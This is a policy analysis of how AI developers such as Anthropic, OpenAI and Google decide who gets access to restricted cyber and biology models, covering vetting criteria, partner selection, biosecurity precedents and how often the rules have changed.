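Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Patients can now get help with lab results, and doctors with more clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model, so Anthropic does not consider Fable usable for professional biology research or drug development. Drug designers therefore need trusted access to use the company's best model in their work, but medical students have little need for it.

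Anthropic opened the program slowly. At the June launch, HLTH (2026), a health industry outlet, reported that selected biology researchers could use Mythos 5 alongside the Glasswing members. By late August, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in the program, which it was setting up with the US government. In early September, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), by the life sciences consultancy IntuitionLabs, still described the program as an invite-only beta. By November, researchers could apply, months after security professionals could apply to the cyber program.

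Anthropic describes the program as giving "life science professionals" access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. On its Mythos 5.2 page, it adds that access goes to "vetted organizations". On an earlier sign-up form, *Claude Mythos access*, the company offered to notify people whose organization "may be eligible" but gave no eligibility criteria. These descriptions amount to "purpose stated", two levels below Red Team Access. US officials help review cyber applications for Specialized Access, but Anthropic does not say whether they also help review applications from biologists.

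As a condition of use, Anthropic by default keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to monitor safety. This could deter companies whose value lies in unpublished molecules. Anthropic is developing a system to monitor data within the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is ready, some cyber customers who already have an exemption can keep it, but Anthropic mentions no equivalent for life scientists.

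Anthropic has published much clearer criteria for scientists who want cheaper access to ordinary models than for biologists who want access to Mythos. To register for its discounted team plan, an applicant must be a principal investigator or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit research institution, a criterion that would rarely leave doubt about who qualifies. Anthropic's AI for Science program offers up to $50,000 in credits per project. Under the program's official rules, Anthropic scores the applications, checks them for biosecurity concerns and gives credits to the highest-scoring eligible ones. A wrong decision about Mythos access could do far more harm than one about credits, which would waste some of Anthropic's computing time.

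The missing criteria matter more because Anthropic now develops drugs itself. *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes Anthropic's own programs for rare childhood muscular dystrophies and its research partnerships with six organizations, including Bristol Myers Squibb. An outside company working on the same diseases would be asking a possible competitor for access. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has refused anyone for this reason, but a rejected rival could not check the refusal against published criteria.

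| Program | Who may apply | What the developer asks about | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Special Access | Select institutions with a service agreement | Governance, biosafety, security, intended use | Factors named |
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organizations | Identity, authority, research purpose, internal controls | Factors named |
| GPT-Rosalind | Organizations | Need for the most capable biology models | Purpose stated |
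| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals at vetted organizations | Not described | Purpose stated |

### Why biologists are harder to vet

A CVE credit is unusually good evidence because anyone can look it up, and it shows that a researcher found a dangerous flaw that went through a public reporting system. Biologists' publications and grants are also easy to check, but they mainly show skill, and a skilled virologist is the person a developer would least want to admit by mistake. Many industry scientists also publish little because their employers keep the work secret.

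Penetration testers can show a contract in which a system's owner authorizes them to attack it. Biologists cannot get equivalent permission from an outside party to work on influenza, because nobody owns the virus.

The purpose of the work is also harder to judge. Anthropic notes that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Sophisticated attackers can use this overlap to disguise a dangerous project as ordinary research. A scientific career does not rule out misuse either. In September, CBS News (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, came from a scientist at the US Army's own biodefense laboratory.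 That case strongly supports OpenAI's insider-risk duties, since vetting the institution would not have stopped him.

Mistakes in biology may also be impossible to undo. A company can patch a software flaw after an attack, but nobody can recall a virus that has started to spread. A developer can therefore reasonably demand more evidence from a virologist than from a penetration tester, though this doesn't justify keeping the criteria secret.

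Biology has an advantage in that many institutions already have people who review risky experiments. National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines require US institutions that receive its funding for work with engineered genetic material to have a biosafety committee, with at least two members from outside the institution. In 2025, NIH began requiring these committees to post their meeting minutes publicly. A registered committee with published minutes is probably the closest thing biology has to a CREST accreditation, and a developer could check it quickly.

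Relying on approval from an institution's biosafety committee would miss some of the most relevant work. These committees mainly review laboratory experiments, and a scientist may use an AI model to design a protein months before anyone handles a sample. The developer would learn that the institution takes biosafety seriously, but not whether anyone had reviewed the scientist's project.

### Select agents and synthetic DNA

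For more than two decades, the US government has vetted people who work with dangerous pathogens. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, facilities must register before they possess any pathogen or toxin on a published list. Each facility names a responsible official, writes plans for biosafety, security and emergencies, and accepts inspections. The FBI checks whether anyone who will have access belongs to a group barred by law, such as fugitives, people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, and most nationals of countries that the US designates as sponsors of terrorism. Approvals last up to three years, and people who are refused can appeal in writing.

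The rules for individuals come close to a published decision rule, because two officials with the same records should reach the same answer. The rules for facilities are closer to "evidence listed", because inspectors have to judge whether a security plan suits the risk. The rules for individuals show that a program can publish precise criteria even when a bad decision could start an epidemic.

An AI developer could reuse several parts of this system. It could accept a current registration as strong evidence that a lab is trustworthy. Because the government keeps the list of registered facilities confidential, the lab would have to show its certificate, or officials would have to confirm its registration. Anthropic's partnership with the government might make that confirmation possible. OpenAI's named overseer already resembles the responsible official. Developers could easily add fixed expiry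 dates and written appeals.

The background checks are harder to copy because a private company cannot search the FBI's databases and could face discrimination claims for refusing people because of their nationality. Registration would also be a poor minimum requirement because it applies to physical possession of listed agents, which most drug designers never handle. The list also would not cover a new pathogen that someone designed with a model's help.

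Customer screening by gene synthesis companies is a closer match. These companies make DNA to order, so a customer could try to buy pieces of a dangerous virus. Guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, revised in 2023, recommends that they check every customer's identity and compare every order with known sequences of concern. If an order contains such a sequence, the company should ask further questions about its purpose. The customer might cite an institutional affiliation, past publications or a biosafety officer who can confirm the work. If doubts remain, the company should refuse the order and can contact the FBI.

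Compliance with this guidance is voluntary. The White House tied screening to federal research funding in 2024, but a May 2025 executive order required officials to revise or replace that policy. The guidance still reaches the "evidence listed" level, and small companies have a way to qualify because it accepts several kinds of evidence.

The most useful part for AI developers is that the scrutiny depends on what the customer orders. Someone who buys a harmless gene only has to prove who they are. Anthropic's classifiers already detect questions about virology, so the company could let biologists do most of their work after a basic check and ask for project documents only when they reach the riskiest topics. This would work less well than it does for DNA, because a gene order is a finished sequence that software can compare with a database, while an AI user might arrive at a dangerous design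 through many questions that each look harmless.

Both industries also face customers who split a suspicious project among several suppliers. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a way for synthesis companies to share information about potentially malicious customers. AI developers could likewise share information about applicants they reject for fraud. But if one company wrongly labeled an applicant a fraud, that applicant could lose access everywhere, so a shared list would need an appeal process.

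### Proposals for managed access

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes applying the checks banks use on customers to AI tools that could help someone design a pathogen. Banks have to verify a customer's identity and refuse anyone under sanctions before they open an account, and they then watch transactions for suspicious patterns. The paper argues that earlier proposals for such checks were too general to put into practice in biology.

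Continued monitoring is the strongest part of the comparison with banking, because it can catch an approved scientist who later does something alarming. It is also where biology and banking differ most. Banks know what money laundering tends to look like because they have seen many cases, but AI developers have very few known cases of biological misuse to learn from. A monitoring system might therefore miss the next case or flag a lot of honest research.

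The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biosecurity, favors managed access, in which developers restrict access to each biological AI tool according to the harm it could enable. Most tools could remain open, with vetting reserved for a few. However, developers would have to assess each tool before release, and small academic teams may lack the expertise.

A 2025 risk index by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, placed 13 of 57 leading biological AI tools in its highest category of concern, and most of those 13 were fully open. The case for strictly vetting users of general models is weaker if a malicious expert can download something just as useful. However, Anthropic concluded from its own assessments that Fable 5 could give such a person capabilities unavailable elsewhere. Specialized tools often need an expert to run them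 and interpret the results, and a general model can supply some of that expertise.

### How three applicants would fare

A private university lab that studies how influenza evades the immune system, with experiments approved by its biosafety committee, would easily meet OpenAI's identity and mission requirements. The professor who runs the lab could not apply alone, because whoever signs the form must have authority to bind the university and must have obtained all internal approvals. The university would also have to name someone to watch for insider threats, and it would have to cover third-party claims against OpenAI if anyone used its access in violation of the terms. OpenAI waives that duty only for government entities that the law prohibits from accepting it, which might include a state university but not a private one. The lab would have a good chance of approval, but the university's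 legal review may cause the longest delay.

At Anthropic, the professor clearly qualifies for the discounted team plan. The plan does little for the lab's influenza work, because Anthropic still limited biologists to Opus-class models when the plan launched. For access to Mythos, the lab can apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, but it cannot tell whether the committee's approval will count.

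The second applicant is a start-up with six employees that designs antibodies on computers and pays a contract laboratory to make them. It takes no NIH money and has no biosafety committee. OpenAI's newer program does not require a committee, and the company's research purpose obviously fits the program's mission. The internal controls are more difficult because, in a company of six, the person who watches for insider threats probably also has the most access. The founders could honestly describe what they do, but they would not know whether OpenAI expects less of small companies.

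The older OpenAI program would be a worse choice, since it requires an existing contract and considers biosafety controls. The start-up doesn't qualify for Anthropic's discounted plan because it is a business. Anthropic created its verification program for professional users like the start-up, but the start-up cannot tell whether its lack of a biosafety committee would count against it. It could hire a firm that provides these committees as a service, which would be a sensible expense if Anthropic published the requirement. Otherwise, the money might not improve its chances of approval. A gene synthesis company would probably sell to the start-up after an identity check and ask for more information only if an order matched a sequence of concern.

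The last applicant is a former virologist who now works alone, testing whether AI models give dangerous biological advice. OpenAI includes biosecurity work among its approved uses but requires a verifiable organizational affiliation, so it would almost certainly refuse this researcher. Anthropic's references to "vetted organizations" suggest that it would refuse too. Anthropic lets any researcher apply for AI for Science credits, but these pay for use of its models and do not relax the safeguards.

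Excluding individuals is consistent with existing practice in biology. People generally get access to select agents through a registered facility, and many gene synthesis companies will not ship to a private address. An institution can supervise its staff and take responsibility for them if something goes wrong. But excluding individuals means that some of the people best able to find weaknesses in the safeguards must first find an institution willing to sponsor them. A researcher without a sponsor could set up a one-person company and apply to OpenAI in its name. That would formally satisfy the affiliation requirement, but the researcher would be the only person available to watch for insider threats.

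## How enterprise partners are selected

Security teams and biologists usually start by filling in an application form. Anthropic and Google have also picked organizations themselves and offered them a restricted model, often before anyone else could apply for it. These organizations include large technology companies, governments and operators of critical infrastructure.

### Invitation and application

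When firms apply for access, the developer compares their evidence with its criteria, however vague, and a firm that is refused knows it and can try again. When access is by invitation, the developer chooses from organizations it already has in mind, so firms it overlooks never receive a decision they could question. Even a developer with a sound criterion will miss some firms that meet it, because it never looks at everyone who might qualify.

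Selecting partners by invitation has advantages when a developer thinks a model is too dangerous to release. An impostor can submit forged documents, but can't easily get onto a list of well-known companies. Invitation is also quick. Many of Anthropic's partners had already used Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks when the company announced Project Glasswing. The drawback is that a developer is more likely to think of a company it already does business with than an equally important one it doesn't.

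### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic did not name the more than 40 other organizations that got access in April. It said it chose the partners because their systems make up a very large share of the software that attackers can target. It gave no threshold, so this criterion rates "purpose stated" on the publicity scale. Anthropic referred open-source maintainers to a separate application and security professionals to the upcoming Cyber Verification Program, but it gave other companies no way to apply.

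Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the partners, or about $2 million each if divided evenly among the first 50 or so.

The list of Glasswing partners is easy to defend on the merits, but a commercial motive would have produced much the same list, and it is impossible to tell from the names alone which consideration mattered more. Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and Apple, Google and Microsoft make most of that software. The early results were also good. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, and that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser. However, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were already Anthropic's business partners before they joined Glasswing,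 since they all offer its models through their cloud platforms.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations and explained its choices more fully. It said a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included organizations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors that Anthropic acknowledged had not been well represented in April. Many of the new partners were vendors whose software other organizations rely on.

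Anthropic did not publish the names this time either, but some became public anyway. CyberScoop's sources named Netskope, a cloud security company, and Rubrik, which manages and protects companies' data. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access. The telecoms company BT was the first British company to confirm it had joined, according to Computer Weekly's *BT looks to strengthen network defences with Project Glasswing* (2026).

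Each new organization invited to Glasswing also had to meet Anthropic's "security requirements" before it got access. Anthropic did not say in June what these were, and in August it mentioned only "strict security control requirements". The closest thing to a published version is the October list of controls for Specialized Access, the top tier of the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic may have required the same controls in June, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

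Justin Beals, founder of the cybersecurity startup Strike Graph, told SiliconANGLE that "opacity is not a security strategy". He argued that organizations with access become high-value targets, and that somebody should keep checking whether they meet a standard. His argument is stronger against keeping requirements secret than against keeping members' names secret. If members are targets, a public membership list would help attackers choose one, but publishing a rule that members must use phishing-resistant login would help attackers very little.

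### Whether importance works as a criterion

Judging by its reason for choosing partners, Anthropic requires that an organization's code be critical to many people. One way to test this is to look at organizations that Anthropic left out in April and admitted in June.

BT's phone and broadband networks across the United Kingdom were just as critical in April as in June, and the model was the same. If BT did join only in June, the criterion cannot explain why it had to wait. Anthropic may have wanted to start with companies that write widely used software, or it may have had room for only a few dozen partners. It may also have begun with the companies it knew best. All of these explanations are consistent with what it published.

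Fewer than 20 countries have more than 100 million inhabitants, so in most countries even a company that supplies electricity to the entire population would fall short of the 100 million figure unless Anthropic counted effects abroad. The United Kingdom, for example, has about 70 million inhabitants. A large Indian bank, however, could reach the figure with domestic customers alone. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported that a small number of Indian organizations had joined, without naming them. Anthropic applied the figure to "most" partners, so it is not a minimum, and it is unclear why Anthropic selected the partners below it.

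The result also depends on how one counts, so two people could easily disagree about the same vendor. Rubrik and Netskope sell to businesses and probably reach 100 million people only if their customers' customers count, but then many mid-sized software vendors would qualify too. ENISA fits the criterion even less well, because it is a public agency and not known for writing software that millions of people run. If the report of its admission is correct, Anthropic probably had another reason for admitting it, such as helping governments prepare.

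Some of the most critical code belongs to organizations that could hardly have joined. FFmpeg, a free video-processing tool, is part of many other programs, and Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in it. Volunteers maintain many such projects and may have no security staff, managed devices or background checks. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organizations in April. In October it launched a free scanning service that open-source projects can sign up for. The service gives maintainers the findings without requiring them to protect access to a dangerous model.

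A company's importance indicates how much good could come from giving it access, but it is a poor guide to the risk. A company that billions of people depend on can still have careless employees or weak login security. Anthropic's unpublished requirements therefore matter more for safety than its published reason for selecting partners.

Admitting the most important partners first makes sense when a developer can support only a few, but importance works less well as a lasting rule for admission. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, and by June it had chosen about 200.

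### The move into Specialized Access

Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access in October without reapplying. Anthropic announced this in one sentence and did not mention a new review.

Anthropic chose Glasswing members because their own code was important, but new applicants for Specialized Access have to show that they are authorized to attack critical systems. A phone maker or a bank could therefore hold the top tier through its Glasswing membership, while a similar company applying now might get only Defense Access.

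There are good practical reasons to let Glasswing members keep their existing access. They had used Mythos models for months, and losing access could have interrupted repairs. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported that Glasswing had helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities. These reasons support continued access to Mythos, but they don't explain why every member needs the most permissive tier.

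Two days later, when it introduced its Cyber Mission, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It launched a separate program that sends models, engineers and threat research to the people who defend power grids, water systems and transport networks. Some of these sectors had been poorly represented in April.

### Vendors that want to build on restricted models

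Membership in Glasswing or the Cyber Verification Program covers an organization's own security work. Security vendors usually want more, because they make money by protecting other companies. Anthropic requires separate approval for three types of services and products.

| Type | What the customer gets | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Finished work that the vendor's staff have reviewed | Open to applications |
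| Constrained product | Results from a defensive tool, with no way to direct the model or see its raw output | Open to applications for Defense Access, with data retention on |
| Unconstrained product | Any other product, such as one that lets customers prompt the model | Not yet available |

A vendor must first get approval for internal use. To offer a managed service, it must then explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, and name a company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to answer in about a week. Serving customers without approval is grounds for removal from the program.

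Anthropic makes these distinctions for the reason described earlier, that fixed outputs such as patches carry much less risk than direct access to a model. On this reasoning, either the product has to limit what the user can do, or someone has to vet the user. Anthropic lets approved users reach Mythos through some third-party platforms, but they have to apply to Anthropic themselves, and a vendor cannot vet them on Anthropic's behalf.

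The rules most restrict companies that sell offensive tools. Escape, a security company that describes offensive tooling as its whole platform, announced that it had joined the Cyber Verification Program and would use the models in its research. But Anthropic accepts constrained products only for defensive work, so an automated attack tool that runs on the models would apparently fall into the unavailable category, even if customers could never type a prompt. That is reasonable on safety grounds, because a customer could use such a tool to attack someone else's systems.

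By default, OpenAI does not let Daybreak users resell their access, embed it in a product or pass it on to customers. A company that serves customers from the same account must keep Daybreak separate from that work. OpenAI's terms for government users also excluded commercial product development.

The ban exempts companies in OpenAI's separate partner program. Sophos, a British security vendor, joined that program in June and uses OpenAI's models in the service that monitors customers' networks for attacks. A vendor with only Daybreak access cannot use the models in customer services this way. Sophos is also a Glasswing member, but it describes using Mythos there to check its own code and the open-source components its customers depend on. The OpenAI partnership has more commercial value for Sophos because it lets the company use the models in a service for customers.

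### Anthropic as a seller of security tools

Anthropic sells Claude Security, its code scanner, and also decides which other companies may sell products built on Mythos. This is a conflict of interest because every vendor that Anthropic turns down or delays is a possible competitor to Claude Security.

Anthropic's safety reason is fairly convincing here. Customers scan code they own and cannot prompt Mythos, so Claude Security would probably qualify as a constrained product if an outside vendor had made it. Anthropic also had a legitimate reason to start with its own product, because it controls the interface and the monitoring and does not have to check anyone else's engineering.

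But the arrangement favors Anthropic commercially. When Anthropic put Mythos 5 into Claude Security on August 21, customers could use it that day, while the integrations with partners' tools were "coming soon". Anthropic charges no fee for the product beyond ordinary model usage. A vendor that builds a similar scanner has to buy the same model from Anthropic and then recover its own costs, so it may struggle to match the price unless it gets a discount. It also has to tell Anthropic what its product does, who uses it and how customers interact with it, which most companies would hesitate to tell a competitor.

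Investors saw Mythos as a possible threat to security companies. Those companies' shares fell in March after Fortune reported that Anthropic was testing the model, according to Reuters' *Anthropic touts AI cybersecurity project with Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic still took on CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks as launch partners, and Sophos joined later. This is evidence against a policy of excluding competitors, but it is weaker than it looks because a vendor that uses Mythos to fix its own code is not yet selling anything that competes with Claude Security. Better evidence would be how many constrained products Anthropic has approved, how long each approval took, and whether any of the products compete with its scanner.

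In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. If such a body also approved vendors' products, vendors would not have to show their plans to a rival. Anthropic currently reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government, but it describes no similar outside role in approving commercial products.

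### Early access at Google

Google also selects who gets its models first. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners because the technology could help attackers as well as defenders. Both groups could use the model only through CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and fixing flaws, so Google also has a commercial interest in who gets access.

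In the autumn, Google began releasing its main models in stages. Gemini 4 Argon went first to a select group in the Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Google did much the same with its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on October 28. Without guardrails, Carbon had scored 88.2% on a test of finding real vulnerabilities and 54.8% on a test of exploiting them (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*).

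Google said little about who qualified. *Gemini 4 Carbon*, a summary of the announcement in the software directory TrustList, describes the first recipients as "a subset of cyber defenders", with other trusted partners to follow gradually through Fairwind. On the Fairwind page, Google DeepMind names healthcare providers and telecommunications services among its high-priority defenders, which is slightly more specific than the priorities described earlier. The program has hundreds of partners, and these descriptions don't explain why one hospital system would get Carbon in October while another would have to wait.

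*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that Google was opening Carbon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on November 10. Anyone with a subscription that starts at $100 a month in the US could then use it, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026). Companies that Google had left out waited 13 days longer than those it had selected. Companies that Anthropic left out of Glasswing in April waited two months for Fable 5, and even then its safeguards blocked much security work.

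Whether Google chooses partners fairly therefore matters less, because its choice can do less harm or good. Anthropic found that the slow part of security work is confirming and patching flaws, so 13 days would let defenders find many problems but probably not fix them all. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary testing of new models before release, and the staged rollout may have left time for that.

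Selection matters for longer when Google restricts a special version of a model. Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools* reports that Google is offering Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber, a version with enhanced security capabilities, to Japanese government agencies, financial institutions and critical infrastructure operators. A Japanese software company outside those groups can subscribe to ordinary Carbon but is not eligible for this offer, even if many people use its code.

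## How stable the criteria have been

Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten the rules of their cyber programs several times in 2026. A testing firm that pays for a certification to qualify, or a bug hunter who buys a security key, may find that the rule has changed by the time they apply.

Access criteria can change often and still be stable if the developer changes them only with notice, for stated reasons and without disrupting access it has already granted. Local authorities similarly revise building codes every few years, but they publish the new code in advance and usually exempt existing houses, so builders can plan. Rigid criteria, which never change, would suit fast-improving models badly.

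Developers sometimes have a good reason to change criteria without notice. If criminals are taking over approved accounts, announcing a new login rule a month ahead gives them another month to act before it takes effect. People need notice when a program tightens its criteria, but few need it when the program loosens them to admit more applicants or permit more work. Other changes only clarify a rule, telling applicants more about it without changing it.

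### Anthropic's page in July, October and December

Anthropic describes the Cyber Verification Program on a help page. Copies from three dates in 2026 differ a great deal.

| | July 17 | October 24 | December 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access levels | One | Three | Three |
| Models | Opus and Sonnet | Opus, Sonnet and Mythos 5.1 | Opus, Sonnet, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 |
| Target for a decision | Two business days | Seven business days | Two days for Defense Access, two weeks for Red Team Access, none for Specialized Access |
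| Guidance on qualifying | A legitimate defensive purpose | Identity details, a description of the work, security controls | The same, plus a list of evidence for each type of Red Team applicant |
| Reasons for refusal | None listed | Five | None listed |
| After a refusal | Report or appeal form | No procedure given | Reapply after seven days |

In July, Anthropic described the program in one part of *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, an article about why the models blocked security requests. Applicants needed a legitimate defensive purpose to get dual-use work unblocked, but Anthropic did not say what would prove that purpose.

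The October version loosened the program in most respects. Members could now use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic had opened the program to customers on Google's cloud, whom it had excluded in July. But the new version was stricter about offensive work, putting exploit development and penetration testing into Red Team Access, which individuals cannot get. In July, a small firm could apply to do this work with little more than a description of it. The firm now needs the credentials and security controls described earlier to do the same work on the newest models.

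Anthropic handled this change fairly well. It announced in August that it would expand the program, about six weeks before it did. In October, it told existing members that they did not have to reapply and could keep using their current models on the same terms. For newer models, it said it would move them to "the relevant new program tier", but it did not explain how it would choose the tier. A company approved for penetration testing in September could therefore keep that access on its older Opus model, but might have been placed in Defense Access for Opus 5.5. Glasswing members kept their place without reapproval "for current models", which leaves room for a new review when later models arrive.

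The October page also gave the fullest account so far of why Anthropic might turn an organization away:

- Its main business falls outside defensive security.
- Anthropic cannot confirm who it is or what it does.
- Its legal and regulatory environment raises the risk that someone could divert the capability or compel access to it.
- It primarily serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, which raises the risk that someone passes the capability on or repurposes it.
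- It does not meet the requirements of the tier it applied for, which rise with the level of access.

Serving police or military customers made Anthropic more cautious but did not rule an organization out.

None of the five reasons appears in the December copy. Anthropic may have stopped applying them or moved them to another page, as it did in October with its detailed security requirements. It may still apply them without telling applicants. A company that sells mainly to police forces cannot tell whether Anthropic has dropped the consideration, which would help the company, or has only stopped publishing it, which would hurt the company. The December version gives government red teams their own route to Red Team Access, so government work alone does not disqualify an applicant, but this does not show how Anthropic treats contractors.

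The appeals section did not last as long. In July, Anthropic said it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly" and linked to a form for reporting mistakes. The section is missing from the October copy. By December, Anthropic recommended reapplying if something had changed or the applicant had stronger evidence. Reapplying helps a firm that forgot to attach its accreditation, but it is less useful if Anthropic misread good evidence, because the firm can only send the same documents again.

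Anthropic's clearest notice of stricter criteria concerns the login and API key rules that take effect for Defense Access on December 15. It had published the date by October 24, at least seven weeks ahead, and it recommended a replacement for the old keys. In October it also said that existing customers would keep their current security requirements. The December copy omits that assurance, so a member who joined in the summer may be unsure whether the deadline applies.

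Members can't easily track such edits from the page itself. The December copy is still labeled "Updated October 6, 2026", although it covers Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. The date seems to mark the launch of the three tiers rather than the latest edit. An applicant who read the page in October and later checked only the date would have seen no reason to read it again.

### OpenAI's changes since February

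OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the post that launched the pilot, that it expected to revise the program as it learned from early participants. At that stage, researchers who needed more permissive models could only express interest in an invite-only program. In April, OpenAI began letting any existing member ask for a higher tier, and in May it set out three levels of access, with GPT-5.5-Cyber at the top.

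In August, OpenAI replaced those levels with Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and described both as available to "approved individuals and organizations". By November 21, it had restricted Red to organizations, without giving a date or reason on its help page. The August sentence covers both tiers together, so OpenAI may never have meant that individuals could get Red. But a few individuals have Red as exceptions, which suggests that individuals were once eligible.

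OpenAI did not move holders of its old top level into the new one. In August, it told customers approved for GPT-5.5-Cyber that they needed separate approval for Red, but could keep using the older model in the meantime. OpenAI plans to remove that model from its API on February 1, 2027, and advises customers to switch to the most capable cyber model available to them. Customers without Red approval may have no model to switch to, because all the newer cyber models require it. Anthropic's promise to existing members has the same weakness, since it covers the models they already use and so ends when Anthropic retires those models.

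Blue has lost value less visibly, because an independent researcher with Blue keeps the same permission but can use it on less of what OpenAI now offers. When OpenAI introduced the tier, it covered GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company called state of the art on cybersecurity tasks. Blue now has no effect on the GPT-6.2 models. On November 21, OpenAI said it was working on extending Blue's reduced refusals to GPT-6 Astra. Nine days later, Blue users had them on Astra only inside organizations approved for Red, and the help page no longer mentioned further work on an extension.

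Other revisions made the criteria easier to meet. In June, OpenAI asked companies that served customers through its API to use a separate organization or workspace for security work. By November, they could turn on Daybreak only for particular internal projects, so they no longer needed a second account.

OpenAI tightened its login rules in steps. Around late April, it announced that individuals with access to its most permissive cyber models would have to turn on Advanced Account Security from June 1. Software passkeys were enough at the time. In July, it extended the requirement to all individual members and required a physical key from September 1. Members without one would return to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI later postponed the deadline for existing members to October 1, so someone who complied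 in June with a software passkey had to buy a physical key within four months.

The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the security key standard, reported that OpenAI was also tightening its restrictions on high-risk organizations and jurisdictions. OpenAI's help pages do not name the affected jurisdictions, which people need to know to plan for the change.

The episode that hurt existing members most came in August, when OpenAI corrected a fault in its identity checks and took Blue away from the individuals affected. It apologized and emailed some of them an invitation to reapply. But it judged the new applications under its current requirements, did not guarantee approval, and at that time allowed no retries or appeals.

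In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user described having access for more than a month, losing it and then failing the new check. Support staff reportedly said they could not restore the earlier result. In another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user reported losing access one day after receiving the welcome email. These reports are unverified and come from a handful of people, but the first closely matches what OpenAI admitted.

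OpenAI has not explained whether the fault had let ineligible people in. If it had, removing them was justified on safety grounds, and a developer could hardly promise to let them stay. That reasoning does not apply to people who were eligible all along. By late November, OpenAI had softened its procedure somewhat. It sometimes offers a second attempt at verification, and it tells members who lose access because of a plan or security setting to check their notice for the requirement that changed.

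While other parts of OpenAI's rules changed, the factors it weighs in each decision, such as "risk considerations" and the applicant's ability to strengthen the cybersecurity ecosystem, had the same wording on June 17 and November 30. That wording is so broad that OpenAI could have become much stricter or more lenient without editing it. Anthropic's list of accepted credentials is specific, so it is more likely to need revision. If Anthropic stopped accepting CVE credits, anyone comparing two copies of the page would notice.

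### Notice, reasons and protection

The main changes compare as follows.

| Change | Direction | Notice | Reason given | Effect on existing members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adds tiers and Mythos 5.1 (October) | Looser overall, tighter for offensive work | About six weeks | Wider access for defenders | Keep older models on old terms |
| Anthropic lists evidence for Red Team Access (by December) | Clarifying | None on the page | None on the page | Not addressed |
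| Five reasons for refusal no longer on Anthropic's page (by December) | Unclear | None on the page | None on the page | Not addressed |
| Anthropic requires stronger logins for Defense Access (December 15) | Tighter | At least seven weeks | None on the page | Keep old security terms, according to the October version |
| OpenAI requires physical keys for individuals (October 1 for existing members) | Tighter | About two months or more | Protecting accounts with access to sensitive capabilities | Must comply or lose access |
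| OpenAI restricts Red to organizations (by November) | Apparently tighter | None on the page | None on the page | Some individuals keep access |
| OpenAI removes Blue from some individuals (August) | Tighter | None reported | Its own technical error | Must reapply without a guarantee |

Both companies gave good notice of new login rules but much less notice of changes to who may join. The simplest explanation is that a login rule stops paying customers' software from working on a fixed date if they do nothing, so the company has to warn them. A change to who may join mostly affects people outside the program, who don't have an account manager and may never learn that they would have qualified a month earlier.

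The need to keep fraud checks private could justify some silence about OpenAI's verification, but it does not explain why OpenAI would say nothing about restricting Red to organizations, since that restriction is public.

Help pages are an incomplete record, and either company may have emailed its members about changes it did not announce there. Such emails would have helped people who already had access, but not someone still saving up for a certification.

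### Terms that a developer can change alone

OpenAI's biology terms give members little they can rely on by contract. OpenAI may modify the terms with "reasonable notice", which includes posting the new text on the application page. Unless OpenAI says otherwise, changes take effect when posted, and a customer who continues to use the program accepts them.

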